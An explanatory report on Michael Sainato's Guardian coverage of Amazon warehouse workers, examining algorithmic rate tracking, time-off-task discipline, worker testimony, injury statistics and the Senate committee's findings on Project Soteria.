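# Michael Sainato's Guardian Reporting on Amazon's Algorithmic Management of Warehouse Workers

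## Who is Michael Sainato, and what has he reported about Amazon's warehouses?

Michael Sainato is a labor reporter at Guardian US, the American operation of the British newspaper the Guardian. His subjects include Amazon's warehouse workers. Software assigns their tasks, times them and supplies the figures that managers use to discipline them. Researchers call this use of software to do managers' work "algorithmic management."

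This account of Sainato's Amazon articles relies on descriptions by other outlets, advocacy groups and a law school, not on the articles themselves. The descriptions cover work from 2018 and 2024. Some credit only the newspaper, so his authorship is more certain for some pieces than for others. A search found no independent accounts of his Amazon reporting in 2025 and 2026.

### Career and method

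Sainato wrote for the Guardian as an outside contributor for more than eight years before he joined its staff. Roush (2023) announced the hiring in February 2023 in *Guardian US hires Sainato to cover labor* and dated Sainato's first contributions to November 2014. Sainato studied English at Binghamton University in New York.

Sainato seems to have written mainly about subjects other than labor at first. The progressive news site Common Dreams gave his focus as environmental and civil rights issues on an undated author page, *Michael Sainato*. By the summer of 2018 he was writing about low-paid work for several magazines. The Nation's author page, *Michael Sainato*, lists articles from that summer on California port truckers who objected to being misclassified and on farmworkers campaigning against Wendy's. Later pieces listed on Vice's *Michael Sainato* cover Indian garment workers, pandemic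 evictions and hotel staff who lost their health insurance. Those on In These Times' *Michael Sainato* cover a lockout and a company's attempt to get rid of its union.

As a freelancer, Sainato used an undated fundraising page, *Independent Journalism Project*, to ask readers for money to visit a North Carolina farmer who had compared contract poultry farming to sharecropping, and to attend a public hearing at Standing Rock on the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Like the farmer's case, his Amazon articles begin with one person's first-hand complaint. They name workers, describe what happened to them, and print the company's response. Some also quote a lawyer or an academic. Sainato also runs a newsletter, *The Labor Report*, with extended material from his Guardian stories.

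### Work in a fulfillment center

Most of the workers in these articles have jobs in fulfillment centers, the warehouses where Amazon stores goods and prepares them for customers. According to Amazon's *Our Facilities*, a center for small goods such as books and toys covers around 800,000 square feet and can employ more than 1,500 people full-time. Centers for furniture and other bulky items range from 600,000 to a million square feet and employ more than 1,000 people.

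Stowers, pickers and packers do most of the work on an order. A stower takes newly arrived products out of a plastic tote and puts each one in a coded bin on a storage tower called a pod. When a customer orders the product, a small mobile robot brings the pod to a picker. According to Amazon, a light shows the picker which item to take; the picker checks it for damage and places it in another tote, which a conveyor belt carries to a packer. The packer scans the tote and each item in it, packs the items in a box or bag of the size the software suggests, then seals the package and sticks on a barcode. A machine weighs and labels the package before it goes to a truck.

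All this scanning lets Amazon locate any product in the building. It also lets Amazon time workers, because they log in by scanning the barcodes on their badges. EunJeong Cheon and Ingrid Erickson, two researchers at Syracuse University, spent two years studying Amazon workers' online communities and interviewed 16 members. They explain in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) that the system counts how many tasks each person completes per hour, which workers and managers call the rate. Workers who fall short of the expected rate risk discipline or dismissal. Fairwork (2025), a research project on working conditions, found that British warehouse staff use the same word for a target set by an algorithm.

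Scanners automatically record "direct" work, which means receiving, stowing, picking and packing. Someone has to enter by hand any "indirect" work, such as restocking stations or clearing away empty totes. One worker whom Cheon and Erickson interviewed learned of this difference only after she moved from picking to delivering totes, noticed that nobody scanned her badge any more, and asked her manager why. Another wondered in his first week how managers knew how many packages he had handled. A third said some colleagues had not known about the tracking until he or someone else told them.

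Academics usually define algorithmic management as "the delegation of managerial functions to algorithms". Cheon and Erickson prefer this term to the narrower "algorithmic control", which tends to mean only monitoring and supervision. Most research on the subject concerns platforms such as Uber, where software largely replaces supervisors. Amazon's warehouses use both software and human managers, who follow each worker's progress on a laptop and talk to workers about their numbers. When a worker complains about "the algorithm", the cause may be a faulty record, a target that somebody at Amazon chose, or a manager's decision about what to do with the figure. These problems have different remedies, and a short news interview will not always show which one the worker faced.

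### The 2018 investigation of injured workers

Sainato's earliest Amazon article with a confirmed byline, "Accidents at Amazon", appeared on July 30, 2018. The National Employment Law Project, an American advocacy group, credits it to him in an endnote to its publication *Packaging Pain* and summarizes it as an investigation of injured workers who ended up homeless, unable to work or without income.

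The best-known case in Sainato's article is Vickie Shannon Allen, a 49-year-old worker at the fulfillment center in Haslet, Texas. Corbett (2018) retold her story in Fortune two days after the article came out, in *Amazon Worker Who Became Homeless After Workplace Injury Speaks Out*. Corbett credited a Guardian investigation without naming the reporter, but the date and subject both fit Sainato's article.

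Allen's workstation lacked a part that keeps products from falling. In October 2017 she hurt her back while using a tote in its place and counting stock in an awkward position. She tried to keep working, but she could not extend the right arm she relied on, and she had trouble keeping up for about three weeks. By her account, Amazon gave her a heating pad and sent her home each day without pay while she was unable to work. The company took nine months to offer her a week of paid leave and did not repair the workstation until June 2018.

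In a video, Allen said that Amazon had offered her $3,500 if she signed an agreement not to disparage the company or talk about what had happened. She declined so that she could speak publicly. By then she had lost her place in a caravan park. "I work for the world's richest man and I live in my car," she said. Business Insider reported that the car was parked in the warehouse's parking lot. She later wrote on her fundraising page that she had found somewhere more permanent to live. Business Insider called her a former employee in one sentence but said a few lines later that she still worked at Haslet.

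Amazon told Fortune that it did not recognize the allegations "as an accurate portrayal of working at Amazon". It said that it was proud of its safety record and that safety was its first priority, and it invited the public to tour its buildings. It neither confirmed nor denied Allen's specific claims about the missing part, the unpaid days and the $3,500, though it may have had privacy reasons for not discussing one employee.

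A second Texas worker, Michelle Quinones, had symptoms of carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve condition of the hand and wrist. She needed surgery to repair damaged tendons in her right wrist, but Amazon's on-site first aid staff dismissed the need. In December 2017 the company's leave team told her to return to work, against her doctor's orders. She lost her apartment, moved back to New Jersey and dropped out of her college classes. She said the ordeal had lasted 17 months, and she was still unable to work when the Guardian published her story. Her case probably belongs to the same investigation as Sainato's July article. InsideHook, which also credits only the Guardian, describes an investigation of workers "left to suffer" after injuries, and those words appear in the article's full title.

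Amazon responded that it follows Texas workers' compensation law and that "this case is no different". That could be true without contradicting Quinones's account, since she complained more about her treatment than about its legality. Her lawyer, Kim Wyatt, had represented other Amazon employees and said that many of their cases involved repetitive injuries. Wyatt's remark suggests that the problem extends beyond Quinones, although a lawyer who represents injured workers meets only people who were hurt and decided to pursue a claim.

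Quinones's injury is more relevant to algorithmic management. A missing part is a maintenance failure that could happen in any warehouse. Repetitive strain is related to how many times an hour a person makes the same movement, which the rate directly affects. Establishing whether faster rates produce more injuries requires statistics.

### The 2024 reports

Six years later, the Guardian described injured Amazon workers who were asking for money on GoFundMe, a fundraising website. HR Grapevine, a trade publication for personnel managers, summarized the report in *Amazon workers injured on the job resort to GoFundMe to pay bills* but did not name the reporter. The subject is similar to that of the 2018 article, but Sainato's authorship of the later one is unconfirmed.

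Keith Williams worked at a warehouse in Rock Tavern, New York, and told the Guardian about two injuries. The second was a sudden pain in his wrist and elbow, which he blamed on repeatedly lifting heavy packages because nobody rotated him to lighter work. He went to Amazon's on-site medical unit, waited an hour and left without seeing anyone. He had been unable to work since, and he had received no disability benefits because he had been with Amazon for less than a year when he got hurt. Williams also appears in a 2024 article in The Nation as a worker at SWF1, a warehouse in the Hudson Valley.

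Nik Moran, from the same Rock Tavern building, smashed a finger in August 2023 and went straight back to work because, he said, the workers' compensation unit "doesn't pay you for the first week". Christine Manno, who worked near St. Louis, Missouri, said repetitive work had given her severe carpal tunnel symptoms, starting in August 2021. She had surgery and returned to work under a doctor's restrictions, but in July 2023 Amazon told her it would no longer accommodate them. Her short-term benefits ran out while she waited for a decision on long-term ones.

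An Amazon spokesperson replied that the three had "chosen to share a lot of inaccurate information" but, as HR Grapevine notes, did not identify any of it. The company also said that it had thoroughly investigated each claim, found some issues and addressed them as appropriate, but it did not say which complaints had merit.

A photo caption in *Senate committee report says Amazon warehouse injuries are more substantial than reported* (2024), from the Missouri public radio station KBIA, described Manno as on medical leave because a large case fell on her in May 2022. The account of her fundraising suggests an injury from years of repetition instead. She may well have suffered both injuries, but someone who read only one of these accounts would learn of only one cause.

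The other 2024 article, published on May 21, is more about surveillance than injury. *Missouri workers file unfair labour practice charge against Amazon*, by the British campaign group Privacy International, credits the article to Sainato but misspells his name as "Salinato". The workers filed the charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces private-sector workers' right to organize. The charge accused Amazon of using "intrusive algorithms" and other surveillance that interfered with this right at STL8, the fulfillment center where Manno worked.

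Wendy Taylor, a packer there, told the Guardian that the tracking of every move made it hard to talk to co-workers about unsafe conditions and high quotas. "You feel like you're in prison," she said (quoted in HR Grapevine's *Amazon workers file charges claiming surveillance violates labor laws*, 2024). Amazon answered that the board had made no finding of unlawful activity and had not yet investigated the charge, which was correct at the time. Banks (2024), in *Amazon Illegally Surveilled Workers With Algorithm, Org. Says*, reported on the charge two days later for the legal news service Law360, which had obtained the document. Her report confirms that the charge existed and what it alleged, but not whether the allegation was true.

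The article also quoted an outside specialist, Seema Patel of Stanford Law School. According to Stanford Law School's *You feel like you're in prison* (2024), Patel said that warehouse employers like Amazon can use artificial intelligence to process round-the-clock video, and often audio, of their workers, and to discipline people on a scale no human manager could match. Privacy International summarized this remark about what the technology makes possible as a statement that constant recording enables Amazon to discipline hundreds of thousands of workers, which is a stronger claim than Patel's words support.

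### What workers' testimony can establish

Interviews like these are good evidence of how a rule affects the people who work under it. Scanner data could show how long Taylor took between two packages, but not that she kept quiet beside a colleague because she thought the pause would count against her. An injury log would not show why Moran went back to work with a smashed finger.

Investigators can also use testimony to decide which records to request. If Allen's account is right, there should be a repair entry for her workstation from June 2018, payroll data for the days she went home early and a draft of the $3,500 agreement. Amazon would hold most of these, so it could check her story much more easily than a newspaper reader, who may find it hard to verify. This weakens the company's standard objection that workers' accounts can't be verified. When a US Senate committee published a report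 on warehouse injuries in December 2024, an Amazon spokesperson dismissed it as a mix of outdated documents and "unverifiable anecdotes". But the committee's staff had interviewed 135 workers and reviewed 1,400 documents from them, along with 285 from the company, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024).

Individual cases cannot show how common an experience is, because the people who talk to reporters are not a random sample. After Allen posted her videos, Tammy Edgar came forward with a similar story of injury and homelessness from another Texas warehouse. "I thought I was alone until I saw her story," she told WSWS (2018), a socialist news site that campaigns against Amazon. The site described the growing number of such reports as a deluge, but the number of accounts that follow a widely shared video depends on the video's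 reach as well as the number of injuries. The following year, WSWS (2019) extrapolated from hundreds of injuries a year at one facility to possibly tens of thousands across North America, an inference that is valid only if that facility was typical.

The bias can also leave out some of the worst cases, because the workers involved may not talk to journalists. Many of the workers whom Cheon and Erickson approached refused to be interviewed, even for payment. Most cited nondisclosure agreements with Amazon or said they had no energy left for an interview, and some did not believe that the researcher was independent of the company. Cheon and Erickson complain that "hearsay and journalistic reports" still overshadow research on algorithmic management. Their own interviews averaged 81 minutes each, go deeper than a news story can, and cover sixteen warehouses in twelve states. But they come from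 only 16 volunteers, most of them in their twenties, whom the researchers found through online forums. Amazon told Fortune that it had more than 560,000 employees worldwide in 2018, and neither so few interviews nor a handful of newspaper cases can reveal what share of them got hurt.

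## How does Amazon measure, warn and dismiss warehouse workers?

Interviews with workers seldom show which part of a complaint comes from software and which from a manager. Amazon's own letters and records are more helpful. The majority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions obtained some of them for *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), which blames the pace of work for high injury rates. Amazon dismissed the report in December 2024. The staff worked for the committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders, and they argue a case against the company throughout.

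Committee staff asked Amazon how it tracks workers, what speeds it requires and how it disciplines people, but received little in reply. Almost half of the 285 documents Amazon handed over were training materials for first aid staff. Amazon says it cooperated with the inquiry, according to Quartz. The committee relied heavily on workers for its account of daily practice, but took definitions and disciplinary rules mostly from Amazon's lawyers and internal files.

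### Rate and takt time

Once a worker has logged in with her badge, each scan adds an item, a place and a time to her record. From these the software calculates her hourly rate and her takt time, the number of seconds between one scan and the next. (Manufacturers use "takt time" for the pace they need to keep up with demand, but at Amazon it is simply this interval.)

Expected rates vary by job. Stowers told the committee's staff that their targets were 220 to 350 items an hour, and pickers reported targets of 350 to 450. The highest targets were for SmartPac, a machine that seals small packages with heat. Three SmartPac workers reported a target of 600 packages an hour, and a fourth reported 500. At 600 an hour, a worker has six seconds for each package and would have to seal 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. One worker supplied a photograph of a whiteboard showing the 600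 target, and committee staff saw a similar board when they toured a fulfillment center in Sparrows Point, Maryland.

Some workstations have a timer that resets with every scan. One man said he had to average 13 seconds or less per scan over his shift, and that stretching, going to the restroom and waiting for a broken machine all counted against him. At that pace, a five-minute absence uses up the time for 23 items. Another worker's limit was seven seconds. A card for a packer near St. Louis listed 37 seconds to tape a box together, fill it, seal it and put it on the conveyor, whether it held one item or 30. Her target of 80 boxes an hour meant 45 seconds each, which left eight seconds a box for anything that went wrong.

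Workers differ in how much they know about these numbers. One packer's manager sent a message to her screen saying she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour since 6 a.m. and ranked eighth out of 63. Fairwork (2024) describes another worker, Aleah, who does not really know how Amazon calculates her rate. She knows only that a slow pace can bring "coaching" or a negative entry in ADAPT, the Associate Development and Performance Tracker, which managers use to record praise and criticism.

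### Idle time and time off task

Amazon has changed its definition of "time off task", so people may use the phrase to mean different things. In November 2020 the company told members of Congress that it started counting after five or more minutes of unplanned time between scans. In 2024 its lawyers gave the Senate HELP Committee a two-stage definition. Unknown idle time builds up when a worker has been logged off the workstation software for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason, or is logged on but inactive. Amazon now records time off task only for workers who have more than an hour of unknown idle time in a shift.

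Three unexplained ten-minute pauses would have counted as half an hour of time off task in 2020, but as none under the newer definition in 2024. Amazon also issues warnings for unknown idle time, so a worker can be warned without having any time off task.

That happened on December 22, 2023, to a worker who, according to the committee, worked at a million-square-foot warehouse in DuPont, Washington. The software recorded 48 minutes of unknown idle time for him between 7:30 and 12:10. When a manager asked why, he said he had needed the restroom several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back, checked that the restroom had been open, and held him responsible for the other 34. The worker got a first written warning. The manager decided how much time to excuse, and one who also excused the time inside the restroom might not have issued a warning.

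### From a flagged pause to dismissal

Managers can follow these figures during the shift. One worker described a bar for each person on the manager's screen, gray during normal work and blue during time off task. A spreadsheet that the committee got from a worker compares people's rates and takt times with company targets at one facility on one day. Internal references in the file indicate that managers at more than 60 facilities use it.

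In at least several buildings, a program called Apollo also gives junior managers a daily list of "audits" they must complete, mainly on the slowest workers. In one audit, the manager asks a stower to recite the targets, which in that case were 250 units an hour and a takt time of 12 seconds. In another, for a different job, the manager notes whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen. Two junior managers said their own superiors pressured them to complete the audits. One of them disliked the task and wondered what would happen if the worker was just having a bad day.

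The fullest account of what happens after a worker pauses for a long time comes from JFK8, the Staten Island fulfillment center where workers later voted to unionize. Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon’s Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute of Their Shifts* (2022) describes guidelines that Amazon gave managers there. Lauren Kaori Gurley wrote the article, which appeared on June 2, 2022, according to Privacy International's *Amazon tracks warehouse workers' "time off task"*. The guidelines date from 2019, and Amazon's law firm filed them with the National Labor Relations Board in February 2020 while defending the company against a retaliation charge. Amazon did not tell Vice whether it still used them.

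Every shift, a JFK8 manager had to use a tracking tool to find the "top offender", the person with the most time off task, and ask about each gap. The manager subtracted breaks, team meetings and any gap with an acceptable reason. If the explanations covered everything, the manager moved on to the person with the next highest total. The time that remained determined the penalty:

| Time off task in one day | No warning in the past 12 months | After a first written warning | After a final written warning |
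|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 59 minutes | First written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 60 to 119 minutes | Final written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 120 minutes or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

A template from March 2019 shows how much depended on the manager's judgment. The manager excused ten minutes in the restroom and five for an equipment fault, but not 15 spent going to the wrong floor, ten talking to a colleague, or 11 that the worker could not remember. The unexcused time came to 36 minutes, enough for a first written warning. In the DuPont case four years later, the manager excused only the walk for a restroom break. Another JFK8 worker's scanner was inactive for three hours and 57 minutes on one day in 2019. The worker could justify an hour and 12 minutes, and Amazon dismissed them for the remaining two hours and 45 minutes.

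These procedures are less automatic than some headlines suggest. At JFK8, the tool added up the minutes and identified the worker, and the thresholds left little choice about the penalty, but a manager still had to hear the worker's explanation and decide which minutes to remove. One such headline is Perillo's *Amazon's Worker Tracking System Can Automatically Fire Employees*, which repeated The Verge's finding that the system could terminate workers automatically.

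Delay can make this conversation less useful to the worker. The Senate HELP Committee found two cases in which a manager gave notice of discipline more than ten days after the idle time. By then a worker may not remember why a scanner was inactive for several minutes. One worker told the committee she carried a notebook to record her time, and another kept a timer running on a watch.

Amazon has also enforced its rules less strictly when it badly needed workers. Michael Garrigan, who managed workers in Phoenix from 2020 to early 2022, said Amazon was so worried about losing people that human resources would cancel write-ups. "It was almost impossible to get fired as a worker," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2022).

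Amazon had already paused discipline for slow work and mistakes in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. According to the NZ Herald, it did not announce the change clearly at JFK8, so some workers there still feared for their jobs. An Amazon team noticed that managers wrote up more workers for behavior, attendance and safety during the pause. The committee takes this as a sign that Amazon was intent on discipline, though the pandemic itself could have caused more absences and breaches of safety rules.

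### Ranking the slowest workers

Amazon handles slow work separately from idle time. In September 2024, Amazon's lawyers told the committee that the company compares each worker's performance every week with that of others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may face discipline, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal. The process covers only entry-level workers who have done the job for at least five hours that week and have worked at Amazon for at least 160 hours, or about four weeks full-time.

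A ranking puts different people at risk than a fixed quota would. Suppose 100 packers have a quota of 250 boxes an hour. If all of them reach it, none are at risk, and if 40 miss it, all 40 are. With the weekly comparison, five packers are always in the bottom 5%, and if everyone speeds up by a tenth, the same five are still there. Nobody can know on Monday what speed will be enough, because that depends on how fast the others work. But the ranking never puts more than five packers at risk, whereas an unrealistic quota could put half of them at risk.

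As of 2020, the process picked out workers ranked in the bottom 5% only if their rate was also half the expected rate or less. With a target of 250, a packer who averaged 130 would not have been picked out even in last place, and in some weeks nobody would have been. The committee could not find out whether this condition still applies. Without it, the process can pick out people who are only slightly slower than their colleagues.

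Leaked Canadian documents describe a similar mixture of targets and rankings. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan Boxes Faster* quotes an internal guide to ADAPT, in which Amazon sets its expectations at the level that 75% of workers reach or exceed. A quarter of the workforce therefore falls short when Amazon sets the target. If the slowest workers speed up or leave, the target will rise the next time Amazon calculates it.

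The guide also makes the bottom 5% eligible for "quality corrective action". The third warning is the final one, and dismissal may follow. Quality here means errors, so the guide does not prove that Canadian warehouses applied the same rule to speed. One worker told PressProgress that often only one or two people hit the target, which is hard to reconcile with a level that three-quarters are supposed to reach. Perhaps his managers asked for more than the official figure. Amazon Canada did not respond to requests for comment.

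American workers also face discipline for mistakes. In a 2018 notice, Amazon threatened to dismiss a JFK8 worker named Bryson if he made six errors within a year, according to Claims Journal. One of his recorded errors was counting 19 products in a bin that held 20.

### Quotas and the number of dismissals

Amazon has changed how it words its denials that it has quotas. In 2022 the company said, "It's a misconception that Amazon has quotas. We do not." In 2023 it said it did not require employees to meet specific speeds or targets. In June 2024 it said it had no "fixed quotas", and in September 2024 it repeated the 2023 claim to the committee. The committee calls these word games and cites a January 2020 letter in which Amazon denied using quotas but described its "target performance expectations" in detail.

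Amazon's denial of "fixed quotas" is the easiest to defend, because the committee accepts that requirements vary between buildings, and even over time for the same job in one building. The 2023 statement is much harder to reconcile with whiteboards that list hourly targets and audits in which managers quiz workers about them. Amazon could reply that missing a target does not lead to formal discipline unless the worker is also among the slowest. Its spokesperson Kelly Nantel did describe the company's "expectations" as safe and reasonable, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Rejects Senate Report on Workplace Safety Standards*.

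The distinction may not mean much to a warehouse worker. One worker told Cheon and Erickson that a manager would treat 99.6% of the expected rate as underperformance unless there was a good excuse. That worker could be well above the bottom 5% and still have a manager come to the workstation to ask about the numbers.

Amazon also says it rarely dismisses people for being slow or idle. It told the committee that the rate of termination for slow work was "very low", and had earlier said that time off task and missed rates accounted for less than 1% of its terminations in 2019. But that figure is a share of all terminations, so it gives little idea of a worker's risk of being dismissed for these reasons.

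Amazon dismissed 18 workers at its JFK8 warehouse between January 1 and February 25, 2020, for more than two hours of time off task in a single day, according to an internal list that Vice obtained. The building had about 5,300 employees around that time, so roughly one in 300 lost their job this way in eight weeks. At that pace, about 2% of the workforce would lose their jobs this way in a year, not counting anyone dismissed for a low rate or after a series of warnings. Eight weeks at one warehouse may not be typical.

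Tracking can affect how people work even when dismissals are rare. In its guidelines for JFK8, Amazon said the aim was to let workers know that managers were checking, not to write everyone up. In an internal report from October 2020, Amazon staff linked discipline for speed and errors to workers' "stress and fear of being terminated".

### Faulty records and workers' tricks

All these rules depend on accurate records, but nearly all the workers Cheon and Erickson interviewed said the tracking often failed to match what they had done. Scanners logged people out without warning. When a conveyor stopped, one worker's missed targets piled up even though she could do nothing about it. The system recorded another worker's hour of work as a break. She was able to clear this up because she got on well with her managers, and she thought others might not be so lucky.

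Cheon and Erickson call the manager a "context prober", someone who looks into an unusual number and decides whether to correct it. In their view, this makes managers the only source of unpredictability for warehouse workers. They contrast this with an earlier study of ride-hailing drivers, who felt they had more control over people than over machines. Managers also have their own targets. One worker said managers "hide hours" by editing records to make their department look more productive.

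Workers use what they call tricks to improve their numbers. A picker with a spread-out route can log out, wait five minutes while the software reassigns it, and log back in for a better one. A stower with ten copies of a book can scan the same copy and shelf ten times, then put them all away together. One picker printed the barcodes for shelves and products and scanned them without walking to each location. Friends at neighboring stations can scan an item for each other so that a short absence doesn't register as time off task.

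The researchers compare these tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy described among factory workers, who competed to beat their quotas and found it satisfying, although their employer gained from the extra output. Most of the Amazon tricks help workers reach the company's targets without challenging them. They may also make the targets harder. If Amazon bases its expectations on recorded performance, as the Canadian guide describes, a worker who stows ten books at once will raise what it expects of everyone.

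Cheon and Erickson had no direct access to the warehouses, and they argue that a partnership with Amazon would have restricted what they could publish. They could report how workers understand the system and try to get around it, but they could not compare workers' accounts with the scanner data or measure how often the workarounds succeed.

### The current rules

Amazon's 2024 letters to the Senate committee appear to be its latest detailed public statement on how it disciplines workers for slowness and idle time. They do not show whether the 30-minute and 120-minute thresholds from JFK8 still apply. The DuPont warning for 34 minutes fits the 30-minute threshold, and in October 2023 a worker told the committee that 30 minutes in a shift led to a written warning at her facility. No similar case confirms that 120 minutes still leads to dismissal.

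More recent reports are about software that assigns people to different parts of a warehouse. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) describes a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing, which rechecks staffing about every three minutes and suggests whom to move. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (2026), many managers have overridden such suggestions. They complained that the software took people away from areas that needed them and ignored workers' strengths and weaknesses.

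Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reported that Amazon concluded recommendations alone would not change managers' behavior and made "hard enforcement" its goal for 2026. The company had tried something similar in 2019, when it told managers at its BFI4 warehouse to rely on a program named AutoFlow, though they could still override it, according to BloombergQuint.

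Amazon replied that it was testing the new software at only a few US warehouses and that managers still made the final decisions, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026). The site also mentions internal documents in which Amazon acknowledged that some warehouses hid hours by editing time records, as Cheon and Erickson's interviewee had said. A related system, Right Link Station, automatically records when support staff check in, and could automatically track some of the indirect work that managers used to enter by hand.

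## Do quotas and robots raise injury rates?

American warehouses must report certain injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety law. An injury is "recordable" if the worker needs more than first aid, misses work, moves to another job or restricted duties, loses consciousness or dies. The recordable injury rate adjusts the number of these cases for the hours people worked:

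Recordable injury rate = (recordable cases × 200,000) ÷ total hours worked

A hundred people who work 40 hours a week for 50 weeks put in 200,000 hours, so the result is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers in a year. A warehouse with 90 cases in three million hours has a rate of 6.

### Amazon and other warehouses

The Senate HELP Committee applied this formula to Amazon's filings and got a rate of 6.54 for 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported an average of 4.8 for all warehouses. The committee says Amazon's rate was 31% higher, though these two figures imply 36%. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees. Those warehouses had a rate of 5.4, which reduces the gap to 21%.

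Only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses are that big. Amazon runs about two-thirds of the country's 255 warehouses of this size and employs nearly 80% of the people in them, so the average it compares itself with is largely its own. The company has defended the choice by saying that the Bureau calculates averages by employer size, but the Bureau uses the size of each building.

The committee did not compare Amazon's large warehouses with other companies' large warehouses, which would have been a fairer test. The published numbers cannot replace that comparison. If Amazon's large warehouses had an injury rate of 6.54, the rate at other companies' large warehouses would have to be around 1 to bring the average down to 5.4, which is hard to believe. Either Amazon's large warehouses are safer than its small ones, or the Bureau's survey and OSHA's records are not very compatible. The committee did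 compare Amazon with non-Amazon warehouses of all sizes, and found that Amazon's rate was nearly double theirs in every year from 2017 to 2023.

| Year | Amazon | US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon usually measures its progress from 2019, when its injury rate was 24% higher than in 2017. The rate fell by 27% from 2019 to 2023, but by only about 10% from 2017 to 2023.

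In its safety report for 2025, Amazon says the recordable rate at its US warehouses fell by 16% that year and by 39% over six years. If the 39% starts from the committee's figure for 2019, the rate in 2025 was about 5.5, still above the 2023 average for all warehouses. Amazon could compare itself only with 2024 industry averages, because the Bureau did not release the 2025 data until November 18, 2026, in *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*.

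The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, reports in *Failure to Deliver* (2025) that Amazon promised in 2021 to halve its injury rate by 2025. Amazon fell short of that goal even when the reduction is measured from 2019. The center calculated that 38% of Amazon's US workers were in buildings where the recordable injury rate rose between 2023 and 2024.

The rate of injuries that keep people off work at Amazon's US warehouses fell by 79% in six years, twice as much as the recordable rate. One possible reason is that Amazon gives more injured workers "light duty" (restricted tasks or a different job) so that they don't miss a day. According to The Nation (2024), the National Employment Law Project (NELP) found 5.1 light-duty cases per 100 Amazon workers, compared with 1.6 at other companies' warehouses. An Amazon representative called the categories "subjective" and said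 competitors report injuries under different codes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics currently lists 2.6 light-duty cases per 100 workers for the whole industry, and 1.5 cases with days away from work.

### First aid and missing records

Amazon decides which injuries to record. Many of its warehouses have a first aid clinic called AMCARE, which the company now also calls a wellness center. The staff are generally emergency medical technicians, paramedics or athletic trainers, and Amazon tells them not to diagnose. Ice, heat and over-the-counter painkillers count as first aid, so an injury the clinic treats this way stays out of the recordable rate unless the worker also misses work or changes duties. The same injury becomes recordable if a doctor prescribes a drug for it.

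This gives managers a reason to keep injured workers in the building. Several safety employees told the committee that their superiors pressed them to limit recordable cases, and one said staff were expected to do all they could to keep workers from going to a doctor. Amazon denies that it discourages anyone from reporting an injury or seeking outside treatment.

OSHA's inspections provide firmer evidence. In 2022 inspectors found that ALB1, a fulfillment center in Schodack, New York, had failed to record 11 injuries in about six weeks. NELP's *Fighting for Safe Work* (2023) estimates that including omissions at that pace would raise the building's annual injury rate by about 50%. At a Texas warehouse, Amazon classed only 7% of 476 injuries as recordable in 2021 and 2022, and OSHA suspected that more should have been recorded. The committee counted recordkeeping violations at about 20 facilities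 since 2022. Amazon calls these "one-off clerical errors". Since 2017 OSHA has been able to cite only violations from the previous six months, which makes it hard for inspectors to tell whether omissions are isolated or routine.

Other employers leave injuries out too. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the case for giving such work to robots, cites estimates that official databases miss up to 70% of occupational injuries. Omissions make Amazon look better than its competitors only if it leaves out a larger share than they do, and inspections of individual Amazon buildings cannot show whether it does.

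### Project Soteria

Musculoskeletal disorders, such as strains, sprains and carpal tunnel syndrome, make up more than half of Amazon's recordable injuries. OSHA warns that stress and fatigue from a fast pace or continuous performance monitoring can make them worse. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023) adds that time-based quotas can make warehouse work more dangerous. Amazon has tried to measure the effect in its own buildings.

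In the spring of 2020, total injuries at Amazon's warehouses, including minor ones, fell 40% below their 2019 level. The company started Project Soteria to find out why. Its analysts used more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks, and looked at 42 possible factors, from the weight people lifted to the warnings they received.

In early March, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon stopped monitoring rates and allowed unlimited unpaid time off, which lasted until May 1. About two weeks after these changes, it paused discipline for slow work, and the analysts concluded that this pause had helped to reduce injuries. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. The analysts also estimated that 15 more hours of flexible time off reduced an average full-time worker's chance of a reported injury by 15%, and that cutting the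 unpaid allowance from 40 hours to 26 would raise injury reports by 25%.

The team called this a causal analysis, but the pandemic changed many things in the warehouses at once, and a statistical model may not separate their effects correctly. Injuries could also lead to warnings. A worker with a sore shoulder may slow down, get a warning and report the injury a week later. Someone with plenty of time off can rest a strained back at home and never report it. Rest probably prevents some injuries, but part of the 15% may be injuries that nobody reported.

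Soteria's team recommended that Amazon keep its pause on disciplining workers for working too slowly while the research continued. It apparently also recommended testing more flexible time off at a few sites. Senior leaders declined both and asked for "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery. In August 2020 the team suggested warning the slowest 3% of workers instead of 5%. Amazon adopted the 3% threshold when it resumed discipline that October, but later went back to 5%.

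The analysts also calculated that pickers could work at 341 items an hour, up from 282, without raising the injury rate, provided that Amazon fully staffed its warehouses, increased unpaid time off by more than 600% and issued far more warnings. The last condition is odd given the team's earlier findings about warnings. The committee saw no sign that Amazon adopted the plan.

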